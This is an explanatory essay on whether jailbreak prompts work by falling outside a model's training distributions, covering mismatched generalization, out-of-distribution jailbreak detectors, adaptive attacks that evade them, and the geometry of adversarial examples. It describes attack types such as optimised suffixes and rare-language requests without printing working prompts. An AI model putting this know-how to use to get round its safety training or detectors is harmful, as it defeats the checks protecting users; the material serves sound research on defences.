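# Do jailbreak prompts succeed by leaving the training data?

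## The claim and the three distributions it could refer to

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as a prompt crafted to get around a system's safeguards. One explanation of why jailbreaks work is that training shapes a model's behavior only on inputs near the training examples, and jailbreaks fall outside that range. If this is right, a defender could simply detect unusual inputs and would have little need to understand the attacks.

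### Two stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. This stage takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The pretrained model has broad knowledge and no particular tendency to decline requests.

That tendency comes from safety training, a later stage with a much smaller set of examples. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. In other exercises, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards it for refusing harmful requests and penalises it for complying.

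Safety training does not necessarily remove what a model learned in pretraining. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024), a theoretical paper, explicitly assumes that the model can still produce harmful answers afterwards. One difference between jailbreaks and adversarial examples is that a jailbreak draws out something the model can do quite well, while an adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that the model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with small changes to its pixels.

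### Density and the data manifold

A distribution assigns probabilities to possible inputs. Its density at a point is how much probability it puts around that point, so inputs are rare where density is low. For text, we can use the probability of a string, which a language model estimates by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Perplexity is the usual measure of how improbable a text is under a model. An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlikely under a given distribution, so the term has a definite meaning only when we say which distribution we mean.

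The data manifold describes a similar idea geometrically. A greyscale photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one for each pixel. A point chosen at random from that space looks like television static. Photographs of faces occupy almost none of the space, and a modest number of changes (the angle of the head, the lighting, the expression) account for much of the difference between them. So researchers assume that real data lie near a surface, the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the space minus the number of dimensions of the surface. An on-manifold input lies on or near the surface, and an off-manifold input lies away from it, where there are no training data.

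Off-manifold and low-density are not quite the same thing. A grammatical sentence in a language that few people write online is good text, so it should count as on-manifold, but its density in a general collection of text is low. The idea of a manifold also fits prompts somewhat awkwardly, because they are strings of separate symbols with no smooth path from one to the next. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) does refer to a manifold of natural language, but the idea better fits the vectors of numbers that a model computes from a prompt.

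### Three links

The explanation is really a chain, and each link can fail by itself.

1. The training link: where data are sparse, training leaves the model's behaviour undetermined.
2. The location link: jailbreaks lie in those sparse places.
3. The detection link: a detector of unusual inputs will therefore catch jailbreaks.

In the training link, "undetermined" means that the data do not settle which output the network produces, so something else must. The network still produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Su and colleagues give a harmless example, a question about who James Bond is followed by a run of random characters. They assume that no text on the internet contains this prompt, but a person can understand it, and their proofs assume that a language model can too. A model may therefore handle a prompt competently even if the training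 data do not cover it. The important question for jailbreaks is whether refusal carries over to such prompts as well as the model's other behavior does.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) suggest that a model's safety training may not extend to every kind of input that its general abilities do, which they call "mismatched generalization". They argue that pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so the model picks up many abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

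The same paper also gives a rival explanation to the location link, which Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The prompt needn't come from a sparse region, since two aims can conflict even where there are plenty of training examples of both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both categories and adds one for lack of robustness and another for mixed attacks. The location link is thus a claim about what share of jailbreaks is due to missing data. Showing that models often fail in sparse regions would not be enough to establish it, because attackers could still find most of their jailbreaks elsewhere.

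Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, observe that defences mainly try to exploit two properties of jailbreaks: their distance from natural prompts and their fragility under small changes. Exploiting the first puts the detection link into practice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, apply this approach inside the model. Their detector learns only from harmless prompts, tracking which other harmless prompts lie nearest to each one as the model processes it, and flags prompts that depart from the pattern.

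The "therefore" in the detection link depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that harmless inputs are less unusual than attacks, which may not hold because people paste all sorts of things into chatbots. The second, which is easier to miss, is that jailbreaks are rare under the distribution that the detector measures.

### Which training data?

Most literally, "the training data" means the text used in pretraining. Addepalli and colleagues map text as nested regions. The outermost holds all possible text, meaningful or not. Inside it is meaningful text, and inside that is the pretraining distribution, which they also use as a stand-in for what users are likely to type. Safety-training prompts form a smaller region, usually but not always within the pretraining distribution. Unreadable attack strings fall outside meaningful text. Jailbreaks that people or programs write in proper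 sentences count as meaningful but far from natural text, and only prompts that nobody designed as attacks fall inside the pretraining region. This schematic map places a prompt by how it was made rather than by its measured density, and a language model may assign a carefully designed attack sentence a probability typical of ordinary text.

Wei and colleagues use a second reading, in which "the training data" means the prompts used in safety training. They define mismatched generalisation as arising when an input is out-of-distribution for the safety-training data but within the scope of the pretraining corpus. Under that definition, the model must have learned enough in pretraining to give a useful answer, so the jailbreak has left one set of training data but remains inside another. This explanation is hard to check from outside, because developers are limited and inconsistent in what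 they disclose about training data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Wei and colleagues could themselves say only that certain inputs were "likely" absent from safety training.

The third candidate is the distribution of a model's activations, which is not training data in the strict sense. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes layer by layer while processing an input, and a jailbreak might produce activations unlike those of ordinary prompts. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) use the vector at the last token of the prompt because they take it to reflect the whole input. They describe jailbreaks as pushing this vector out of the area where plainly harmful prompts cluster and "into an unmonitored space", which seems to mean a region where data are sparse. But in a figure caption they write that jailbreaks move harmful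 activations "into the benign space", which would put them among harmless prompts, where data are plentiful. A detector of unusual activations would be much more useful in the first case than in the second.

Even "ordinary" needs a definition at this level. *TERM* (2026), a paper on defending models without knowing the attack in advance, plots jailbreaks against four sets of harmless prompts, including general instructions, school mathematics problems and a mixture, and the plots differ depending on the set. It also uses the change that one layer makes as its vector, whereas Gao and colleagues use the layer's full output.

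Writers switch between these readings, sometimes within one paper. In their abstract, Hu and colleagues call harmful requests in the past tense or in another language "in-distribution", but in their introduction they place the same requests just outside the distribution observed during training. Both statements can be true. The paper distinguishes the true distribution of language, *q*, from the finite dataset *D* that developers draw from it for adversarial training (training on deliberately difficult inputs). A translated request can be natural under *q* and still have no close neighbour in *D*.

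### Three inputs, placed three times

There are three types of input to consider. The first is a harmful request followed by an optimised suffix, a string that an automated search has found to make the model comply. The string is often unreadable. The second is a harmful request in a language that rarely appears online. The third is a harmful question in ordinary English.

| Input | Under pretraining text | Under safety-training prompts | Under ordinary activations |
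|---|---|---|---|
| Request with an unreadable string | Rare | Rare, unless developers trained on such strings | Needs measuring |
| Request in a rare language | Low share of the whole, normal within its language | Probably rare | Depends on the languages in the reference set |
| Question in plain English | Common | Common or missing, depending on topic and wording | Needs measuring |

The unreadable string fits the explanation best, since it has low density under both kinds of training text. But a string that no person can read isn't necessarily improbable to a model. Web text contains many such strings, including encoded files, and Wei and colleagues think large models probably learn to follow one such encoding during pretraining.

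Whether a request in a rare language counts as unusual depends on what it is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so some languages are indeed rare in pretraining data. But a detector that flags a request for its language will also flag a recipe in that language. If the detector compares the request only with other text in the same language, the request may not stand out.

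The plain English question is the hard case. It reads naturally, and a language model should assign it a fairly high probability. If the model answers it anyway, its exact topic or phrasing may never have come up in safety training. The question would then fall in a coverage gap, the set of natural requests that safety training should have covered but did not. It would be outside the training data if that means safety-training prompts, but not if it means pretraining text. The internal reading does not resolve this ambiguity, because the activations could resemble those of harmless questions, harmful ones, or neither.

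Confusing these distributions can make an argument fail even when each step looks sound. For example, a filter that reliably detects text that is rare in pretraining may still miss jailbreaks that are rare among safety-training prompts, because they may not be rare in pretraining.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Maple and colleagues instead divide the number of harmful responses under attack by the number of responses they evaluated. If an attacker sends ten versions of each request and exactly one version of each works, the rate is 100% by request but 10% by response.

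Success has no standard definition either. Maple and colleagues note that some studies count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt, and others require an answer that serves the harmful purpose. Wei and colleagues counted on-topic answers without grading their quality. Because a model may answer some harmful requests without an attack, Maple and colleagues also send each request in its plain form and consider the success rates with and without the attack together.

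A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The detector usually gives each input a score, and moving the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more harmless inputs, so neither rate means much alone. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 prompts, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 999 harmless prompts, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Zhang and colleagues test on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, where about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

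The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Zhang and colleagues include questions that only sound alarming, such as one about a fictional character's criminal history. Harmless but unusual text, such as computer code or writing full of typing errors, is a harder test for a detector that flags unusual prompts.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of measure by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. If an attack succeeds half the time and the detector catches 90% of attempts, the attack would succeed undetected 5% of the time. The multiplication is exact only if the detector catches successful and failed attempts equally often.

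In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. (Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" in a weaker sense, for an attacker who chooses the next prompt after seeing how the model answered the last.) Zhang and colleagues give the attacker full access to the model and the detector. The attacker then looks for prompts that work and that the detector classifies as ordinary. This tests the location link directly, because if every jailbreak had to lie in a sparse region, and the detector measured that sparseness correctly, knowing about the detector would help the attacker very little.

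## Why training leaves a network undetermined away from its data

A network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, usually start at small random values. Gradient descent then changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the training examples. The training link is the claim that this procedure leaves the network's behavior undetermined where there are no examples. A linear classifier is enough to illustrate how.

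### A linear example

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. Suppose inputs have 10,001 coordinates, but only the first is nonzero in the training data. It is positive for one class and negative for the other. The data lie on one axis, so their codimension is 10,000.

A training example affects the error only through the classifier's total for that example, so its contribution to the gradient is the example itself multiplied by a number. The whole gradient is therefore a weighted sum of training examples, as Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) point out for least-squares problems in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. Here every example has zeros in the last 10,000 coordinates, so the gradient does too, and gradient descent never changes those 10,000 weights.

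Suppose training ends with a weight of 1 on the data axis, and each of the 10,000 other weights stays at its starting value of 0.1. The classifier gets every point on the axis right. The point at 1 on the data axis is a distance of 1 from the class boundary along the axis, but the shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to the weight vector, which has length √(1² + 10,000 × 0.1²) = √101. The weighted sum at this point is 1, and each unit of movement along this route lowers it by √101, so the boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away. A slightly longer step gives the wrong class. The step is almost perpendicular to the data (about 84° from the axis) and changes no coordinate by more than about 0.01.

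Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because test points from the same axis also have zeros in the other coordinates. Random noise would probably not reveal it either, because the 10,000 small effects mostly cancel in a random direction off the axis, and a step would typically have to be about 10 long to change the class. An attacker therefore has to find the right direction, and the classifier may still classify most unusual inputs correctly even though training left it undetermined there.

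Tanay and Griffin (2016) analysed this geometry in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, and that tilting the boundary can bring it arbitrarily close without affecting accuracy. If the unused weights in our example were 1 instead of 0.1, the step would shrink to 0.01 and every training point would still be classified correctly.

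### The gap depends on how the network is trained

If the unused weights start at zero, they stay at zero, and the point at 1 is a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, brings the unused weights close to zero from any starting value. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Training on the data restores the weight on the data axis, but nothing restores the others. The table assumes that weight decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step and that the weight on the data axis stays at 1.

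| Training steps | Each unused weight | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |

The data are the same in every row. A lack of data therefore permits the weakness but doesn't by itself cause it.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters too. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven datasets with plain stochastic gradient descent and with two optimisers that rescale each coordinate of the gradient, Adam and RMSProp. Accuracy was similar, but the networks trained with plain gradient descent held up much better against noise and adversarial changes. (In our example Adam would leave the unused weights alone as well. If the data lay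 along a slanted line, its rescaling could move the weights out of the span.)

Real data always vary at least slightly in every direction. Ma and colleagues' analysis of a linear model also covers directions with very little variation. At each training step, the error in a weight is multiplied by 1 − ησ², where η is the step size and σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. With a step size of 0.1 and a variance of 1, the error falls by 10% per step. With a variance of 0.0001, it falls by about 1% in a thousand steps. Training does correct such weights, but so slowly that it may end before they are accurate.

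*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) offers a rival explanation based on this slowness. In its example, a classifier can't tell birds from insects by wing size alone, because wing size varies a lot but overlaps between the two groups. The classifier also needs a feature with little variance, such as the presence of a beak. The paper argues that because training is slow in these low-variance directions, the boundary ends up too close to the data. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes a related case in which the boundary tilts to fit one awkward training point. Weight decay prevents the tilt, but the classifier then gets that point wrong.

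Language models contain something very close to the linear example. A model stores an input vector for each token in its vocabulary, and some tokens rarely occur in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that, if a model keeps separate vectors for reading and producing tokens, the input vector of an unseen token either stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. They used this to find such tokens in many models, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, and these tokens can cause garbled output. In contrast, every training step adjusts all the vectors for producing tokens, even those for tokens that never appear in the data, because the model has to learn which tokens not to produce.

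### The tube around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives an argument that also applies to curved manifolds. Suppose an attacker may move any point on the data manifold by up to ε. A robust classifier must then be right at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube around the manifold. In ordinary space, the tube around a one-dimensional curve is three-dimensional. The tube always has the full dimension of the surrounding space, while the training examples all lie on the manifold at its core.

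A higher codimension means more independent directions leading off the manifold. In the linear example, with starting weights of 0.1, the distance to the boundary falls from about 0.71 with 100 unused axes to about 0.1 with 10,000 and 0.01 with a million.

One remedy is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered copies of each example so that it is right everywhere in a ball around that example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a fixed number of examples, the share of the volume of the tube around the data that these balls cover falls towards zero as codimension grows. One of their artificial datasets has 450 training points on two parallel squares, each 20 units on a side. Balls of radius 1 around those points cover both squares, but in 502 dimensions, by their formula, they cover at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1 around the squares.

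A point outside every ball can still be classified correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the closest training example, made no errors on the two squares at any codimension tested. Adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable with the same data, and even with 6,498 points they were less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. The nearest-neighbour result is less surprising given the linear example, where a step perpendicular to the data axis adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training example, so the nearest one stays nearest. The errors thus come from sparse data combined with a method that extends the labels badly.

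Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles, and the networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. At a codimension of 1, 88% of the attacks' changes were within 10° of perpendicular to the data, compared with the 11% expected by chance. At a codimension of 100, the share was 96%, but this is less informative because about 92% of random directions would also fall within that range. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), they replaced the ball around each example with the region closer to that example than to any other, and reported better robustness on handwritten digits.

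### A theorem for two-layer networks

Neither argument so far proves that training a non-linear network produces the weakness, but Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove it for a simple case in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Each of their network's *m* hidden units takes a weighted sum of the input and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The second layer adds the units' outputs, on average half of them with a minus sign, and the sign of the total gives the class.

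They make three main assumptions:

- The data lie exactly in a linear subspace (a flat surface through the origin) of the *d*-dimensional input space, with codimension ℓ.
- Gradient descent trains only the first layer.
- The first-layer weights start as random draws with variance 1/*d*, a standard choice.

The number of examples and their arrangement within the subspace don't matter. As in the linear example, training never changes the part of each unit's weight vector perpendicular to the data. Melamed and colleagues use this to show that the output changes quickly as an input moves off the subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the slope in the steepest perpendicular direction is at least √(*k*ℓ/(2*md*)), where *k* is the number of units active for that input. If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are perpendicular to the data, this bound is about 0.47.

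A steep slope doesn't guarantee that the class changes, because units can switch on or off along the way. To prove that the class does change, Melamed and colleagues require the number of perpendicular dimensions, ℓ, to be at least 32(*m* − 1)log(*m*²*d*), which is much larger than the number of units, *m*. For 100 units and 100,000 input dimensions (*d*), that is about 66,000. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so one step can strengthen the units that push the output towards the wrong class without strengthening the rest. The same direction (or its reverse) works for every input in the subspace, and only the length of the step differs.

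For inputs near the boundary, this step becomes tiny relative to the input as *d* grows, but the constants are large. In the case with 100 units, if a quarter of them are active and favour the wrong class, the theorem guarantees only that a step of about 56 times the network's output is enough, while a typical input has length 316. The theorem is therefore better evidence of a mechanism than of how small real adversarial changes are.

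The two remedies from the linear example also work here. Starting with much smaller weights reduces the perpendicular slope, and so does L2 regularisation, which multiplies the upper bound on the slope by (1 − ηλ)^*T* after *T* steps, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In an experiment with a three-layer network, attacks off the subspace needed larger changes to the input when the starting weights were smaller, but attacks within it needed almost the same changes as before.

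Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Curvature matters because a direction perpendicular to the data at one point may run along the manifold at another, and training then changes the weights in that direction. For flat data, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that two-layer networks are almost linear in perpendicular directions over the short distances relevant here, so the linear example approximates them fairly well.

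Networks may be more predictable farther from the data than these results suggest. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs often moved towards a constant, roughly the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. Adversarial inputs were an exception. A very unusual input can therefore produce a cautious answer, while one much closer to the data produces a confident mistake.

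### When training starts from a pretrained model

Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, or further training of a pretrained model, so any weights it doesn't change keep their pretrained values. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyze fine-tuning in a two-layer linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The first layer computes features of the input, and fine-tuning changes those features only within the span of the new data. But fine-tuning also changes the final layer, which turns features into an output for every input. The network's output can therefore change even on inputs for which the new data don't determine the correct output.

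On ten image datasets, fine-tuning the whole network averaged 85% accuracy on familiar kinds of images and 59% on unfamiliar ones. Training only the final layer averaged 83% and 66%. Kumar and colleagues got better results on both kinds by training the final layer first and then the whole network. This method may not protect the network's existing features as reliably as they hoped, since *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found in simulations that it distorted features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

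In a language model, this reasoning applies most directly to activations. The gradient for a layer's weights lies in the span of the activations that enter that layer during training. But few directions are likely to be missing completely. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, then 4,096 independent vectors are enough to span the space, and a few dozen prompts of ordinary length contain that many tokens. The problem more plausibly lies in directions along which safety-training prompts vary very little, because learning is slow there.

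### What does not carry over to prompts

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but can change a prompt only by whole tokens. A model turns each token into a vector, but someone typing a prompt can exploit a weak direction near that vector only if other tokens happen to lie along it.

The token vectors don't seem to form a smooth surface either. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested four open models and in each rejected the hypothesis that the vectors lie on a manifold without sharp curvature. Only 33 to 68 tokens per model failed the test, out of vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000. This is enough to reject a smooth surface overall, but it doesn't show how irregular most of the space is. The test also covers only single tokens, so it doesn't show what shape the activations for whole prompts have.

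The theorems show why a tiny change to an input might be enough for an attack, but a jailbreak doesn't have to be a small change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position*, a paper on adversarial research with language models. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack on a classifier, because the correct answer changes too. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change so that the correct answer stays the same. A harmful answer to a jailbreak is a failure whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker can rewrite the entire request.

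To limit attackers to small changes in meaning, we would need a way to measure those changes. Deleting the word "not" changes one token and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a translation may share no tokens with the original and mean the same thing. Distances between token vectors don't solve this, since Robinson and colleagues warn that distances along the surface may not match differences in meaning. For images, keeping a change within ε is a rough way to ensure that the picture looks the same, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether two prompts ask for the same thing. We therefore have no agreed way to draw a tube around the harmful requests in safety training and check whether a jailbreak falls inside it.

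## Whether adversarial images lie off the data manifold

With images, unlike prompts, researchers can generate the data themselves and so know the manifold exactly. They can then test whether adversarial images lie off it.

### A manifold known by construction

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it at 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a point in 784 dimensions. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image (two for the shift, two for the shear and one each for size and rotation), so the possible images form a six-dimensional surface.

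Stutz and colleagues trained networks to recognise the letters, then attacked them with an algorithm that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each successful attack, they adjusted the six numbers to find the closest image on the manifold. The search almost always returned the original image, which means the attacks had moved the images almost perpendicularly away from the manifold. If an attack had partly rotated the letter, the closest image would have been a slightly rotated letter. They got the same result on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from 50 neighbouring images.

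They also argue that we should expect this, because a well-trained network makes very few errors on the manifold, so its loss (the measure of error that training minimises) is nearly flat along the manifold. The attack follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which is perpendicular to the manifold if the loss is flat along it.

However, a random change would also be nearly perpendicular to the surface, at an angle of about 85°, because only 6 of the 784 dimensions run along it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial images lie off the manifold, but weaker evidence that networks are especially fragile in off-manifold directions. The measurement also can't be used to detect adversarial images, because it requires the original image, which a defender wouldn't have. Stutz and colleagues make this point about their approximated manifolds.

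### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then attacked the same networks by changing the six numbers instead of the pixels, so every image they tried was a genuine member of the dataset. They also required the image to keep its true class. Such on-manifold adversarial examples exist but were much harder to find. On FONTS, they look like ordinary letters at a different angle or size. For handwriting and other real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a generator to approximate each class, and one resulting attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8.

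Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of the usual pixel attacks barely changed unless the networks had undergone adversarial training. The researchers conclude that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes that any imperfect classifier makes on new data. An attacker searches for these mistakes instead of coming across them by chance, as a tester does. Training on such examples also reduced test error, especially when there were few training images.

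Pixel attacks fit well with the claim that networks fail off the data manifold because they weren't trained there, since adding more images from the manifold still provides no examples away from it. On-manifold attacks don't fit a simple version of the claim that errors come from leaving the manifold, in which a network is reliable wherever the data distribution puts probability.

### Errors where the data are densest

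Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. A point leaves the data manifold only if its distance from the centre changes. Their attack moves a point only along its own sphere, so the point stays on the manifold and the correct answer never changes.

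One network was trained on 50 million points and then made no errors on 20 million test points. The attack still found points on the inner sphere that the network misclassified. They were an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

All points on a sphere are equally likely in this dataset, so even a perfect density score could not separate these errors from correctly classified points. The network trained on about 25 million points from the inner sphere, but in 500 dimensions the closest of them to a new point on that sphere would typically still be about 1.2 away. An input can therefore be typical of the distribution and still be far from every training example.

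Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any classifier on this dataset gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles it. The bound grows so slowly because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a patch that covers 1% of the surface is close to almost every point.

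More data can remove the errors completely. Gilmer and colleagues tested a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, which let them check each of its 500 axes separately. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 axes had the wrong length, but the mistakes averaged out and it made no errors on 20 million test points. When they kept supplying new points during training, the same network got every axis right.

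Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit does little to constrain networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the data would allow a much more robust network. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) similarly shows that a fairly robust classifier exists on a sphere in 100 dimensions when each class occupies only a small region of the sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the spheres result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

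### Changes that carry real information

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial changes are meaningless noise that happens to cause a network to make mistakes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They changed each training image slightly so that a trained network put it in some other class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with incorrect labels. They trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

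When Ilyas and colleagues picked the wrong class at random, the new networks got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a stricter version, they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so anything a person could recognise in the training images suggested the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the classes in ordinary photographs. They call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the class but a small change to the image can reverse them.

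Their theoretical model, in which each class follows a normal distribution, shows how this could happen. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements:

| | Average in class A | Average in class B | Standard deviation | Accuracy if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 1 | −1 | 1 | 84% |
| Second measurement | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 98% |

The best classifier weights each measurement by its average in class A divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of class A scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and a positive score means class A. A change of only 0.125, nearly all of it in the second measurement, brings the score to zero. The data justify the large weight here, whereas the dangerous weights in the previous section's linear example were left over from the random start. The altered point also isn't very strange, since about 4% of genuine members of class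 A are at least as far from their class average as it is, measured in standard deviations.

These results are compatible with those of Stutz and colleagues. Suppose cats and dogs differ in both shape and faint fur texture. An image with a cat's shape and a dog's texture would be off the manifold because no real photograph combines them, but the network would be responding to a texture it had correctly learned to associate with dogs.

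Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes of adversarial examples, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced some that contain no useful features. His attack searches for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed wrong class. A network trained on standard adversarial images classified 23.7% of real photographs correctly, but one trained on his images classified only 2.5% correctly, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

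Nakkiran describes his method as an attempt to step only in off-manifold directions, but he didn't measure the distance to a manifold. He did show that some weaknesses are specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this in their reply and note that it strengthens the connection between useful features and attacks that transfer between networks.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, try to explain why the boundary between classes lies so close to the data. They propose that early in training, the boundary moves until it almost coincides with the image manifold. Further training then forms shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. A network could instead learn a boundary that cuts across the manifold,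 but they argue that shallow dimples are easier to learn. In this model, an attacker needs only a short step off the manifold to cross the boundary.

This model gives a different interpretation of the relabelling experiment. The adversarial images lie on a slightly shifted copy of the manifold, on the far side of the first network's decision boundary. When a second network is trained on these images, its boundary follows the shifted copy and dimples towards the original images. This puts it close to the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies ordinary photographs fairly well.

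In small examples with two- or three-dimensional inputs, Shamir and colleagues could watch the boundary approach the data and then form dimples. For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They measured how much of an attack's effect came from the part of the change along this approximate manifold, and how much larger the change had to be when restricted to it. The table compares their measurements with what a linear approximation predicts if the network's sensitivity is not biased toward any direction.

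| Dataset | Surface dimensions | Share of all dimensions | Share of effect along surface | Extra size of on-surface attacks | Extra size expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 2.0% | 8% | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.2% | 4% | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 2.4% | 2% | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Attacks along the manifold need much larger changes, but mostly because the manifold has so few dimensions. Adversarial changes were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and the difference was small. On MNIST, the network was more sensitive along the manifold than we would expect by chance. These results are a serious objection to the claim that training specifically makes networks sensitive in off-manifold directions, although the autoencoder only roughly approximates the manifold.

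Another objection is that, on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary was already small when the weights were random, although it did fall in the first few rounds of training. Nakkiran's images are also hard for the model to explain. They too lie just across the first network's boundary, so the model implies that a second network trained on them should end up with a similar boundary, but it didn't. Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial changes often transfer between networks.

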